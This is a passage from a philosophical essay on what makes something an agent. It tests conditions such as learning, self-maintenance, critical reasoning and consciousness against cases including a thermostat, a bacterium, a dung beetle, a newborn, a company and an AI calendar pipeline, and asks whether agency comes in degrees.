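| Tabletop robot | Pettit: yes | unclear | yes | no | yes | no | Pauer-Studer: no | no |
| Wall thermostat | unclear | Pettit: no | yes | Kagan and colleagues: no | yes | no | no | no |
| Lectern | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
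| Lookup table | yes | unclear | Pettit: no | no | only in behaviour | unclear | only in behaviour | unclear |
| Puppet's body alone | no | no | Pettit: no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Lisbon chain | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | unclear |
| Calendar pipeline | depends on the model | unclear | yes | through its notes | Perrier and Bennett: doubtful | no | unclear | unclear |
| China brain | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | unclear | yes | Block: doubtful |
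| Car with driver | driver only | driver only | driver only | driver only | driver only | driver only | driver only | driver only |
| Fermat team | yes | unclear | yes | unclear | yes | no | unclear | unclear |
| Bacterium | unclear | unclear | yes | unclear | yes | Barandiaran and colleagues: yes | no | unclear |
| Dung beetle | yes | unclear | yes | unclear | yes | yes | no | unclear |
| Newborn | unclear | yes | yes | yes | unclear | yes | no | yes |
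| Company | Pettit: yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | Tomczyk: possible | List: possible | List: little or none |

None of the added conditions helps exclude the car with its driver, Ruth. She is robust, learns, maintains herself, reflects and is conscious, so a critic can always say that the car and driver together have these features because she does.

Four conditions clearly exclude the robot: learning, self-maintenance, critical reasoning and consciousness. Excluding it counts in their favour only if we already thought it was not an agent, so it is more useful to see what else they exclude.

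### A bacterium, a beetle, a newborn and a company

A swimming bacterium senses whether the concentration of food around it is rising or falling over time, but not which direction the food is in. If the concentration is rising, it mostly keeps going. Otherwise, it more often turns in a random direction. One state of the bacterium therefore carries information about its surroundings and guides its movements, so on a plain reading it meets the three conditions about as well as the thermostat does.

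Requiring critical reasoning would exclude the bacterium, requiring consciousness probably would, and requiring learning might. Bennett's unity condition, which was the best way to make situational robustness precise, might also exclude it, because a short rule about rising and falling concentrations describes how it swims. Barandiaran and colleagues would consider it a mistake to exclude the bacterium, and so would Fermín Fulda, who argued in 2017 that single-celled organisms are agents but not cognitive ones.

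Tyler Burge defended a similar view in 2009. He thought that a paramecium, a larger single-celled organism, acts when it turns its body so that its mouth faces food, but not when proteins pass through its membrane. In his view, the turn is an action because it is coordinated behaviour by the whole organism and comes from its "central behavioral capacities". It is hard to say what these are in a creature without a nervous system. The nucleus is an obvious candidate, but it helps to regulate almost everything a cell does, including much that Burge wouldn't call action.

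Many biologists would not object to excluding bacteria. According to an essay from the John Templeton Foundation, the predominant tendency in modern biology is to see no need for agency in cells and bacteria. The essay also discusses a film in which a white blood cell seems to chase its prey, and suggests that we shouldn't automatically deny purposes to simple organisms. The charge that excluding bacteria is chauvinistic is therefore weak, because people who study bacteria disagree about whether they have any agency.

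The case against requiring learning is stronger for insects. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) describes a dung beetle that takes a ball of dung away from the pile so that other beetles can't steal it, and must avoid accidentally circling back. If someone pushed the beetle off course and it found its way out again, that would be good evidence of robustness, no matter how much of the routine it had inherited. Requiring the beetle to have learned the routine would exclude it for the wrong reason. Pettit, who accepts ants and bees as agents, would have to agree. Only someone who thinks that goals require feelings needs to know whether the beetle is conscious before calling it an agent.

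A demand for critical reasoning excludes newborn babies, because they can't assess their desires. Donald Davidson's view that only creatures with language have the beliefs and desires needed for action would exclude them too. Excluding newborns looks like chauvinism if we think that a hungry baby turning towards the breast is trying to feed. But a defender of either condition could say that the turn is at first a reflex, set off by a touch on the cheek, and that the baby becomes an agent only as it learns to get milk in different ways. If so, a demand for situational robustness might also exclude newborns.

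Requiring critical reasoning for agency would exclude newborns. A newborn would still matter morally because it can suffer and has a life ahead of it, and neither fact depends on whether it is already an agent, so we should not classify it as one just to protect it. But critical reasoning is a poor condition on agency because it would also exclude a two-year-old who drags a chair across the kitchen to reach the biscuits.

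A company may pass the test of critical reasoning that the toddler fails, because it can have committees that examine its aims. But if agency requires consciousness, the toddler passes and the company almost certainly fails, at least if List is right about group experience. List would consider it chauvinism to exclude companies on this ground, because economists explain what firms do without asking whether firms feel anything. Someone who found agency in companies as implausible as Searle found beliefs in thermostats would see no mistake in excluding them.

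Self-maintenance is the only condition that excludes the robot but clearly admits the bacterium, the beetle and the newborn, and may admit the company. It is harder to defend when applied to machines. It would exclude the Fermat team, however well the team handled setbacks, because proving the theorem did nothing to keep the team in existence. To answer the charge of chauvinism, Barandiaran and colleagues need to show that the team's behaviour differs from an agent's in some way that matters to explaining it.

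### Agency by degrees

Any condition that sharply divides agents from non-agents, as all of these do, will classify some cases awkwardly. Shea avoids this by treating agency as having several dimensions, as Chai and Railton do with their seven capacities. On this view, the thermostat has very little agency, the beetle has more, and a company has a lot. We also don't have to accept that installing spare sensors can turn a device into an agent.

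This describes the cases better, but it doesn't by itself answer the objection. Height comes in degrees too, and a man who is 1.5 metres tall has some height without being tall. If any degree of agency makes something an agent, the thermostat is still one, and the defender has accepted the critic's result. If an agent must have a certain amount of agency, the three conditions aren't sufficient, and we need to know how much is required. The boundary may be vague, as it is for tallness, but the defender should still be able to say what would put a system well above it.

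A bacterium maintains itself but can't plan, while Ana's pipeline can plan but doesn't maintain itself. Neither has more agency overall unless we decide how much each dimension counts. An engineer choosing a system to manage a warehouse will care about planning and robustness. Someone deciding whom to blame for an accident will care about critical reasoning, and a biologist studying the origin of life will care about self-maintenance. Each of them can get what they need from a profile of capacities, without a total score.

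### Whether "agent" names one kind of thing

Some philosophers go further and deny that there is a single kind of action or agency to measure. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, argues that actions someone performs because they are aware of reasons for them need a different model of explanation from purposive actions performed without such awareness. When a company closes a factory because its directors have discussed the losses, we can cite their reasons. But we explain a dung beetle's route away from the pile by what the behaviour achieves, and the beetle may not be aware of any reason for it.

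The order in which philosophers have studied these kinds of agency may have made them harder to understand. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, says that philosophers have mostly started from human intentional action, which makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler forms. They describe what animals lack rather than what animals do. List and Pettit started with a simpler case, a robot, and their critics complain that their account never reaches human agency.

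The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes what it calls the standard theory, on which an action is something that beliefs, desires and intentions cause in the right way. It defends the theory by distinguishing several kinds of agency. If bacteria are agents without mental representations, the theory is too demanding as an account of all agency, but it may still be right about intentional agency. One could similarly defend the three conditions as an account of a more basic kind of agency that humans share with robots, while accepting that they are too weak as an account of human agency.

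In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle question the assumption, common to all these accounts, that agency belongs purely to an individual system. A calendar pipeline can move a meeting only because Ana has given it access and her colleagues treat its edits as hers. That is a good reason to mention the pipeline's surroundings when explaining what it can do. But the three conditions already refer to an environment. A clerk also needs Ana's authority to move her meetings, so dependence on others doesn't show that a system lacks its own agency.

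Derek Parfit thought that once we know how someone's body and mind are connected over time, it can be an empty question whether the person at the end is the same as the one at the start. Whether a thermostat is an agent may be an empty question too. Once we know what it registers, what its dial does and how little its behaviour varies, there may be no further fact to find, and we would only have to decide how to use the word "agent".

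The critic claimed that the thermostat isn't an agent, assuming that the meaning of "agent" was already clear. If the word has several meanings, the claim is true in some of them and false in others. But the critic can instead ask whether a concept that covers thermostats, robots, people and firms is useful. McCarthy's comparison with counting 0 and 1 as numbers suggests that it is, while Rupert's comparison with jade suggests that it isn't.

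This is a bigger problem for List than for Pettit. Pettit can let "agent" cover a wide and rather uninteresting range of things, because his main claims are about persons. But if there are several kinds of agency, List has to show which kind social scientists' explanations of firms require, because he argues from indispensability. An economist's model in which a firm cuts production when its sales fall might need only the simplest goals and representations. A court that fines the firm because its directors knew of a danger and ignored it has to attribute much more to the firm, and the success of the economist's model wouldn't show that the firm has those further capacities.
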